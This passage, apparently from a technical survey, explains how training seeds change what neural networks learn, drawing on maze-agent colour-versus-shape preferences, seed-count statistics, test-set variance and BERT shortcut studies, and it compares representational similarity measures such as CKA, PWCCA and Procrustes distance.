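An agent that reads only the red channel gets no signal from a green line on black, so it goes to the gem. An agent that reads only the green channel detects both objects, and the green line looks exactly like the training line, so it may well choose the line. Both agents could be following the same rule, "go to whatever looks most like the training line", in different channels, even though someone who scored this as a test of colour against shape would say that the first follows colour and the second follows shape.

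The original backgrounds were textured, with colours unevenly spread over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the two results became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, but those that preferred the green line did not, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

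If the choice of channel also explains the original test, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they respond weakly to red. A linear regression across the 100 agents supported this, with the preference between the two lines accounting for 56% of the variation in the preference between gem and red line (R² = 0.56). However, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have relied mainly on shape and only secondarily on green.

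Another result does not fit the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the object, and expected them all to generalise alike. When the agents were tested with a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so a choice between channels cannot explain the split. The researchers had no explanation, but perhaps some agents relied on shape while others avoided the unfamiliar green signal.

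A test that forces a choice between two features cannot identify a third feature that the network may be using instead. One warning sign is a result that changes with a detail that should not matter, such as whether the non-yellow line is red or green. Another check is to remove one feature at a time and measure how much competence falls.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this with photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Earlier conflict tests had suggested that convolutional networks rely on texture. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture away, a standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall outline, it kept 83%. With a finer grid, which also breaks up small parts, it kept only 28%. The network depended most on local shape, which the earlier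 tests had missed because they compared only "shape" and "texture".

The two kinds of test measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a conflict test shows which cue dominates when cues disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The network may still contain the losing feature. In the maze, a removal test could show each agent a single line in pure red or pure green. An agent that reads only the green channel should find the green line quickly and the red one no faster than if it were invisible.

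### Preferences across many training goals

Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young used a much larger set of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then further trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, for a total of 108 agents. Training runs with a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward, brought the total to 298.

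For testing, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 episodes with each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither, so they could distinguish a loss of competence from a lack of preference.

They then checked whether each agent's choices were coherent, meaning that a single score V for each object could account for them. They used the Elo system, which also rates chess players. It gives the probability that an agent chooses object A over object B as

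P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this, since most of the test objects had never appeared together.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, but the size of the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to all the agents, the strength of a feature was 8.9 for a cross, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. The cross outweighed all three colours, but the diamond outweighed only black. This is another reason not to generalise from one pair of objects to colour and shape as a whole.

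Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross. The list of candidate features should therefore include features from earlier training stages, even if they are absent from the latest one.

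Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That argument is reasonable for broad averages, such as the greater influence of shape. But the 96 two-stage agents without distractors all started from the same 12 first-stage runs, so a chance outcome in one of those runs could affect eight later agents.

Results for individual goals are even less certain. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, but Brown and Young's model, with the fitted values, predicts that such an agent would choose a red cross over a blue diamond only about 55% of the time. The gap could come from the seed or from the model's simplifications, and one run is not enough to tell which. The study shows that training goals shape preferences, but it does not measure how much preferences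 vary when only the seed changes.

### Detectors or goals

A sceptic could say that these agents have detectors rather than goals. On this view, an agent that reaches the yellow gem is only moving towards whatever activates its green channel, and saying that it "wants the gem" adds nothing to the explanation.

These agents take a different route in each maze and still arrive in about four steps, whereas an agent that had memorised a sequence of turns would fail in a new maze. Their continued competence is therefore some evidence that they are pursuing a target. Langosco and colleagues applied their formal comparison, between pursuing a goal and following a fixed procedure, to agents on a small grid. The probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that reliably went to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that had lost its competence. The calculation requires a list of possible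 goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Coherent choices rule out erratic behaviour, but they don't show that the agent represents a goal internally. A simple detector that responds more strongly to some objects than to others would also produce a consistent ranking. The 89.73% figure therefore shows only that the agent's choices follow a stable pattern.

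Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a deeper objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively because the result depends on how the observer describes the possible goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. The maze agents illustrate this, since "yellow things" and "things bright in the green channel" both fit their behaviour until someone tests them with a green line.

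This objection weakens claims to have found an agent's one true goal. It matters less when comparing seeds, which only requires a description that predicts what each agent will do in new situations. If one agent competently goes to the gem and another competently goes to the line, the difference matters to their designers whether or not "goal" is the right word.

Stronger claims need further evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected several kinds of evidence from a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance, so it was not relying on particular layouts.

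They also gave it a choice of two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. Because the grids were otherwise the same, the difference can be attributed to the key rather than the layout. The researchers could also recover a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from its internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

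## Training enough seeds and reading the spread of behaviour

A disagreement set can show which feature one trained network relies on, but a network trained from another seed may rely on a different one. To learn how often each outcome occurs, researchers have to train networks from many seeds and test each one. With too few seeds, they may miss a fairly common outcome.

### How many seeds it takes to see an outcome

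If a fraction *p* of seeds lead to some outcome, such as an agent that follows shape, the chance that none of *n* independent seeds produces it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an outcome that occurs in 20% of seeds, the chance that none of three seeds produces it is 0.8³ = 0.512, or about half.

| Share of seeds with the outcome | Chance that 3 seeds miss it | Chance that 10 miss it | Chance that 100 miss it | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
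|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 51.2% | 10.7% | Almost 0 | 14 |
| 5% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 82.2% | 1,533 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate of an outcome that has not occurred. The limit is the rate *p* that leaves a 5% chance of not seeing the outcome in *n* seeds, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 100 seeds without the outcome, its rate could still be 3%. The approximation is poor for very few seeds, where the exact limit is 26% for ten seeds and 63% for three. Three agents that all follow colour are therefore weak evidence even that most seeds would do the same.

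Estimates of how agents split between behaviours are just as rough. If seven agents out of ten follow colour, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 79%.

### One maze agent in 512

To look for rare outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the seed. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent, number 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. White is bright in all three colour channels and yellow has no blue, so an agent that relied mainly on the blue channel might choose this way, but nobody has checked whether agent 439 did.

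With 1,000 mazes per pair, luck cannot explain a strong preference, so agent 439 does behave differently. We can be much less certain how often training produces such an agent. One case in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. Even if the rate is exactly 1 in 512, a second batch of 512 agents would have a 37% chance of containing none.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this agent by searching 22 measurements per agent with clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting. A search that wide is likely to turn up odd results by chance. Their list of outliers includes an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Its preference scores were all between 45% and 50%, and they call the cycle almost surely a statistical artefact. If an agent has no preference among three colours, noise sets the direction of each of the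 three comparisons, and two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a quarter of such agents would appear to have circular preferences. Testing the same agent on new mazes would show whether an odd pattern is real.

### Why a mean can hide two kinds of network

Suppose a group of agents choose between a red line and a green line, and on average they choose red 50% of the time. Perhaps no agent has a preference, or perhaps half always choose red and half always choose green, in which case the mean describes none of them.

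The standard deviation across agents separates these two cases: it is near zero in one and 50 points in the other. But it can't distinguish every pattern. Scores spread evenly from 0% to 100% have a standard deviation of 29 points, and so do scores with half at 21% and half at 79%. The safest way to report the results is to plot each network as a dot, or at least to draw a histogram. The maze agents trained on a yellow line were a mixture of the two cases.

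Clusters like these occur in other tasks too. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trained 270 transformers on an ambiguous classification task. They found that regularisation, which discourages overfitting, led to several separate peaks in the distribution of how well the models generalised.

The range from lowest to highest score is a poor substitute for the full distribution, because it tends to widen as researchers add seeds. A range from ten seeds and a range from 100 are not comparable.

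### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two networks can also get different scores because the test set is finite. When a network classifies an image with low confidence, the seed may change the answer, and a few answers that are correct by chance raise the score without making the network better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows how to separate this noise from real differences.

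Let eᵢ be 1 if a network gets test example *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let εᵢ be the share of seeds whose networks get that example wrong. A network's test error is the average of its *n* values of eᵢ, so the variance of test error across seeds is

Var(test error) = (1/n²) · [ Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) ]

The first sum is the variance that would arise if every network flipped a separate weighted coin for each example. The second adds up the covariances between different examples. These are positive on average if networks that fail on one example also tend to fail on others, which is what makes one network worse than another. Subtracting the coin-flip part and rescaling gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error, meaning the error on an unlimited supply of similar examples:

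σ² = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

Suppose that half of the networks get each of 100 test examples wrong. If the networks guess independently on every example, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is exactly what the coin-flip term predicts, so the estimated real variance is zero. If half of the networks instead get every example right and the other half get every example wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points and, under the formula, all of the variance comes from real differences. Each example has the same error rate in both cases, so only the covariances between examples distinguish them.

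Jordan applied the formula to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and to two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018. Each BERT run continued training the same published model on a small task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. The noise figures for BERT follow from the other two columns.

| Networks | Runs | Spread on the test set | Expected from noise alone | Estimated real spread |
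|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |
| BERT-Base | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

After 64 passes through the training data, the best and worst CIFAR-10 networks differed by 1.4 points on the test set, but almost all of this was noise. Jordan confirmed this by splitting the test set in half. The quarter of networks with the highest scores on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

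The two BERT models have about the same noise, but BERT-Large has 100 times as much real variance as BERT-Base. Training BERT-Base many times and keeping the best run therefore mostly selects for luck. In Jordan's runs, the top 15% of seeds on the validation data beat the average by just 0.09 points on the test data. Doing the same with BERT-Large selects networks that really are better.

Jordan concludes that in standard training, all seeds perform almost equally well on the distribution that the test set came from, so most of the variation between runs is harmless in this sense. Seeds with equal accuracy can still give different answers to the same input. Two exceptions to the conclusion are unstable training, as with BERT-Large, and a change in the kind of input.

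The formula also works for preferences, because the proof makes no assumptions about what eᵢ records. For example, eᵢ could be 1 when an agent goes to the gem in maze *i*. The estimate is noisy with only a few seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, a variance measured from ten seeds has a standard error of almost half its value. The estimate can also be negative, which means only that the data show no real spread.

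### When the inputs change

Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated their real spread on several test sets. It was 0.034 points on the standard validation images and 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them. It was larger on three sets of clearly different images: 0.179 points for ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings), 0.181 for ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch. With the ImageNet-Sketch spread, the best and worst of 50 networks will differ on average by more than a point on sketches.

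No seed did well on every test set. A network's accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). The strongest correlation, between accuracy on sketches and on artistic renderings, had an R² of 0.14, perhaps because the renderings include many sketches. Testing seeds on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore doesn't show how well they will do on another.

These differences are still small, but they can be far larger when a test targets a specific shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, where they trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On new examples similar to the training data, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

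They then used sentences designed to catch a network that says yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On these swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Results for the five types of sentence in this group were as follows:

| Type of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
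|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Noise cannot account for a standard deviation of 17 points, because it would contribute at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences. But it could account for all of the spread on the ordinary examples. Jordan also proves a lower limit on the noise for networks whose collective votes match the true frequencies of the classes. For three classes, 9,815 examples and an error rate of 16%, that limit is a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A hundred draws from a bell curve that wide typically span about 1.2 points, which is the range that McCoy and colleagues observed.

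The copies of BERT seem to have differed mainly in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, rather than splitting cleanly into those that used it and those that understood grammar. Always following the shortcut would give 0% on these sentences, guessing 50%, and perfect grammar 100%. Most copies scored below 50% on swaps, and the best reached only 66%. Every copy failed on the passive sentences, and testing more seeds would not have found a network that handled them well.

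*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. People often treat such networks as interchangeable, although they may behave differently in use. A shortcut that every seed learns is a separate problem. In McCoy and colleagues' results, the swaps show underspecification, while the passives point to a cause that all the runs share, such as the training data or the pretrained weights.

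D'Amour and colleagues measured the spread in accuracy among retrained image classifiers on ObjectNet and on artificially corrupted photographs, and used a permutation test to compare it with noise. Such a test can shuffle each image's right and wrong answers among the networks, which preserves the image's difficulty but removes any tendency for one network to do consistently well. If the real spread is larger than in nearly all of the shuffled versions, the networks differ by more than chance. The test is useful when there are too few seeds to estimate the real variance precisely.

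### Training data that pull towards two rules

The spread across seeds also depends on the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each data mixture. For the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and the off-distribution test contained only sentences for which the two rules give different questions.

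The networks also had to copy some statements. Copying doesn't favour either rule for questions, so Qin and colleagues could vary the grammar of these statements freely. They compared statements in which a clause interrupts the main sentence, like the one about the unicorn, with statements in which any extra clause comes at the end. All the networks reached 100% on ordinary test questions. None of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule without interrupted statements to copy, but most did when all the copied statements were interrupted.

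Mixtures of the two kinds gave inconsistent results. In some runs, off-distribution accuracy settled near 100% or near 0%, which means the network applied one rule throughout. In others, off-distribution accuracy kept swinging while the training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in accuracy from one saved version to the next.

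The final scores formed two clear peaks only when the unstable runs were excluded, because those runs' scores filled much of the space between the peaks. An unstable run's final score also depends on when training stopped, so two saved versions of one network may differ as much as two networks trained from different seeds. Testing several versions of each network saved late in training can reveal this variation before anyone attributes it to the seed.

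The variety of the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five sentence structures, training was stable, but the networks memorised those structures and could not apply the correct rule to very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the correct rule if the statements were of the interrupted kind. Consistency across seeds can therefore fall before it rises as variety increases.

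### One training set, two complete rules

Arithmetic with finite groups offers an even cleaner test, because researchers can list every possible input. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two into a third, subject to a few conditions. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In another group of 120 elements, each element pairs one of the 60 reorderings made by an even number of swaps with one of the two positions of a switch.

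In one experiment, researchers gave the elements of both groups the same 120 labels, chosen so that the two operations often agreed. Of the 14,400 ordered pairs of labels, 7,920 (55%) had the same answer under both operations, and these formed the training set. The other 6,480, on which the answers differed, formed the complete disagreement set. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, changing only the starting weights. About 90 memorised the training pairs without fully learning either operation. About four learned the reordering group, and about six learned the group with the switch.

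These numbers are too small to show which group is easier to learn. If both were equally likely, ten successful networks would split at least as unevenly as four to six about 75% of the time. The researchers therefore trained 10,000 smaller networks on a similar pair of groups with 24 elements each. Of these, 93% learned neither operation, 6.5% learned the reorderings of four objects, and 0.5% learned the alternative, so the reorderings were learned about 13 times as often as the alternative. A run of 100 seeds would have had a 61% chance of missing the rarer outcome entirely.

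For a different pair of groups, which agreed on 75% of inputs, the networks only ever learned one. The order of the two elements never matters in that group, so it may be easier to represent. But the researchers found no measure of a group's own complexity that always predicted which one the networks would learn.

They had more success with three measurements of the trained networks: the final training loss, the overall size of the weights, and the local learning coefficient, an estimate of complexity that is lower when the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much. Networks that had learned the more common group tended to have lower values on all three. But none of the measures reliably identified which rule a network had learned, because many networks that had learned neither group also had a low loss and a low coefficient. Those networks may have learned some other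 simple rule. The loss and the coefficient were also so closely correlated that the experiment could not show which mattered.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

These networks trained on all the examples at every step, with no randomness after the start, so in principle the starting weights determined the outcome. But a tiny change to those weights might have led to the other group, so the researchers also tested when the outcome became robust. They took saved versions from throughout a run, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and continued training. If the noisy copies still ended with the same operation, the outcome was already robust at that point.

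The outcome became fixed some time after the start, but well before it showed in the network's answers on the disagreement set. One run briefly moved towards the group with the switch around step 600, then returned to the reordering group. Noise had more effect on the run during that move. The same test would work for a maze agent. Copies made early in training may split between colour and shape, while later copies all agree.

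Further training on ambiguous examples can change a network's behaviour even when it already fits those examples perfectly. The researchers first trained networks on random samples from the whole table of the reordering group, and all of the networks learned it. They then continued training on only the ambiguous pairs, which both groups share. About 7% of the networks lost part of what they had learned about the other pairs, while still answering every shared pair correctly. When the networks started from the other group, the figure was 8%.

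### When weight differences become behavioural

The experiments with groups show when different weights lead to different behaviour. A successful run ends at a minimum of the training loss. A slightly different start may lead to a different minimum with an equally low loss, so training favours neither. Whether the two networks behave differently depends on what the minima have in common.

When trained on random samples from one group's table, networks with different seeds ended with different weights but consistently learned the same operation, differing only in how they computed it. When trained on the pairs that two groups share, the networks had data that did not determine 45% of the table, and networks with different weights could give different answers there. They still always answered all the shared pairs correctly after training on a random 60% of them.

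Many different tables would fit a random sample, but the networks can still learn the whole table from it because they are much more likely to learn a regular rule than an arbitrary one, and only one regular rule fits the sample. Differences in weights therefore lead to differences in behaviour when at least two rules fit the training data and training can reach either one. If only one rule fits the data, or if the network's design and the training method make one far easier to learn, the seeds will differ mainly in the order of their hidden units or in how they carry out the same rule.

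### Varying starting weights and data order separately

A seed usually controls several things at once. In the maze experiments, it set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so a difference between two agents could come from either. McCoy and colleagues also varied two sources of randomness together. To separate the effects, researchers need a different random number generator for each source. Setting two seeds is not enough if both sources draw from one generator, because changing how many numbers are drawn for the starting weights also changes the order of the data.

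Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10 with separate random number generators for the starting weights, the order of the images, and the random changes (such as mirroring) applied to them. In short training runs, each source contributed part of the spread in accuracy. After four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.45 percentage points when all three varied and 0.38 when only the starting weights did. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158, and varying either of the other sources alone also gave about the full spread.

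The contributions therefore don't add up to the total variation, and there may be no useful answer to what share of it comes from starting weights. Long training amplifies even tiny differences. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 passes through the data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds.

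Those figures describe ordinary test images, so the choice between two features could still depend mainly on one source of randomness. A grid of runs can show whether it does. For example, ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders make 100 combinations. Suppose half of the trained agents follow colour and half follow shape. Two agents that share neither source will then agree about half the time. If agents with the same starting weights agree 90% of the time, while those with the same data order agree only 50% of the time, the starting weights largely determine the feature. If sharing either source alone makes no difference, the outcome depends on the particular combination or on something the grid does not control.

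Repeating a few combinations exactly helps separate these last two possibilities, because rounding on a graphics processor can make even identical runs diverge. Reinforcement learning also needs random number generators for the agent's actions and for the environment. Fixing the action generator does not fix the agent's experience, which also depends on the agent's weights.

The 100 runs in such a grid contain only ten sets of starting weights, so they are not 100 independent samples of behaviour that depends on those weights. A type of starting weights that occurs 5% of the time has a 60% chance of being absent. D'Amour and colleagues faced the same limit with BERT. They used five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each, which gave 100 models but a sample size of only five for behaviour that depends on pretraining.

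## Comparing activations instead of weights

A disagreement set can only reveal features that someone thought to test, whereas comparing hidden activations doesn't require choosing features in advance. Researchers run two networks on the same inputs, record how every hidden unit responds, and compute a similarity measure, a number for how alike the two sets of activations are. The common measures ignore the order of the units, so a relabelled copy of a network gets a perfect score without anyone having to match units. In *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) prefer activations because they reflect how a network handles actual data. However, similarity scores have a poor record of predicting how seeds differ off-distribution.

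### Which differences to ignore

Let X be a matrix of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit, and let Y be the corresponding matrix for the other network. We first subtract each unit's average from its column, so that every column averages zero.

Reordering the units swaps columns of X. If each row is a point in space, a rotation turns all the points together around the origin and preserves the distances between them. An invertible linear transformation is more general because it can also stretch some directions and shrink others. The next layer's weights could undo any of these changes, which is one argument for ignoring them all.

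Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend that a similarity measure ignore rotations and changes of overall scale, but not other invertible linear transformations, for two reasons. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all activations of full rank, whatever the network has learned. Second, these transformations can stretch some directions more than others, which matters in training because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. Separately trained networks tend to share these directions.

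Rescaling ReLU units one by one can leave a network's function unchanged, but a similarity measure that ignored both this rescaling and rotations would have to ignore every invertible linear transformation. A measure that ignores rotations but not this rescaling can therefore give a network a less than perfect score against a rescaled copy of itself.

### Three measures

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

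CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared overlaps between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. It also equals the overlap between the two networks' tables of how similarly they respond to each pair of inputs. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

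Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on, which gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of these directions keep changing after a network's performance has settled. They took such directions to be noise and proposed projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, which gives them less weight:

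PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the *i*th weighted sum of X's units, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column for unit *j*. The weights come only from X, so swapping the networks can change the score.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures what is left:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

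Q can be any rotation or reflection. ‖M‖\* is the sum of the singular values of M, which are the amounts by which M stretches space along perpendicular directions. If Q could only reorder units, this comparison would be activation matching. Researchers usually divide X and Y by their overall sizes first, which keeps the distance between 0 and 2.

| Change to X | Linear CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes, after dividing by size |
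|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Rotating the layer | Same score | Can change | Same score |
| Multiplying all units by one positive number | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Rescaling units separately | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Other invertible linear transformations | Can change | Can change | Can change |

None of these changes to Y affects PWCCA, because Y does not affect its weights. The order of units cannot affect PWCCA, because its formula sums over them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), however, lists PWCCA as sensitive to unit order.

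The measures also differ in how much they count weak patterns of activity. Suppose each network has two units. The first unit responds identically in both networks, and its column has length 10. The second unit's column has length 3 and is unrelated to anything in the other network. CKA is 10,000/10,081, or 0.992, so the networks look almost identical. PWCCA is 10/13, or 0.77. The Procrustes distance is 0.17 out of a possible 2. If the weaker unit determines whether an agent follows colour or shape, CKA will barely reflect the difference.

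### A perfect score for opposite behaviour

The agents from the section on unit matching show a more basic problem. Network A outputs *s*, the side of the yellow object, and network B outputs *t*, the side of the line. Their activations are identical in training, so every measure gives a perfect match.

On inputs where *s* and *t* differ, the agents always move in opposite directions, but all three measures still show a perfect match. The units now correspond in the opposite order, which does not affect the measures. Both networks separate the same two groups of inputs but assign opposite actions to them.

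The difference appears only when the inputs include both cases where the features agree and cases where they disagree. With all four combinations of *s* and *t*, the two networks' activations are uncorrelated, so CKA and PWCCA are both 0 and the Procrustes distance is 2, its maximum. Comparisons of activations on a disagreement set should therefore add inputs on which the features agree.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

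Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing a similarity measure by whether it matches each layer of one network to the layer at the same depth in a network trained from another seed. Across ten image classifiers, CKA matched the correct layer 99.3% of the time and PWCCA 11.1%. The test assumes that networks trained from different seeds learn similar features, so it cannot show whether a measure detects when they learn different ones.

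Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that don't. They began with two informal tests on BERT, and each exposed a weakness.

The specificity test compared copies of a model pretrained from different seeds. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layers of two copies differed more from each other than the seventh layer differed from any other layer in the same copy. CKA and Procrustes did better on this test.

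To test sensitivity, they removed principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary, starting with those along which they vary least. They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the activations, to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. In the last layer, they had to remove 97% of the components before the CKA distance exceeded the usual distance between seeds, and by then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance passed its own threshold with about 85% of the components removed, when the probe's accuracy was about 70%. For PWCCA, the figures were about 55% and 75%.

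They then replaced these tests with a general procedure:

1. Collect a set of networks or layers that differ in some way, such as their seed.
2. Choose a behaviour to measure, such as accuracy on a particular test, and take the best performer as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and the difference in their accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger difference in accuracy, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

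The table gives their rank correlations (Spearman's ρ), averaged over layers where they repeated the test for several.

| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and removed components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Off-distribution, word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
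| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Off-distribution, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Off-distribution, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image classifiers: training seed | Off-distribution, corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The high correlations in the first two rows come from large changes, such as moving to a different layer. The last four rows match the situation of someone comparing seeds.

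The word-overlap row uses the 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The measures detected some of the off-distribution differences even though the activations came only from ordinary sentences. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers, at about 0.65. In the last layer, the correlation fell to 0.19 for CKA but was still 0.57 for PWCCA.

A correlation of 0.55 is too weak to classify an individual network, since distance accounts for about 30% of the variation in ranks. The procedure also needed the off-distribution test to choose the reference network from which it measured distances.

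When the pretraining seed varied too, most of the relationship disappeared. On the numbers test, the correlations at most layers were not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues tested the image classifiers on 19 types of corruption, and the Procrustes correlation ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for one type of noise. They could not compute PWCCA for these classifiers because the layers had more units than there were images.

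### Why the measures miss differences between seeds

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results. Accuracy varied less between networks on these tests than on the word-overlap sentences, so there was less to predict. It may also be harder for a measure to account for variation from pretraining and fine-tuning at once.

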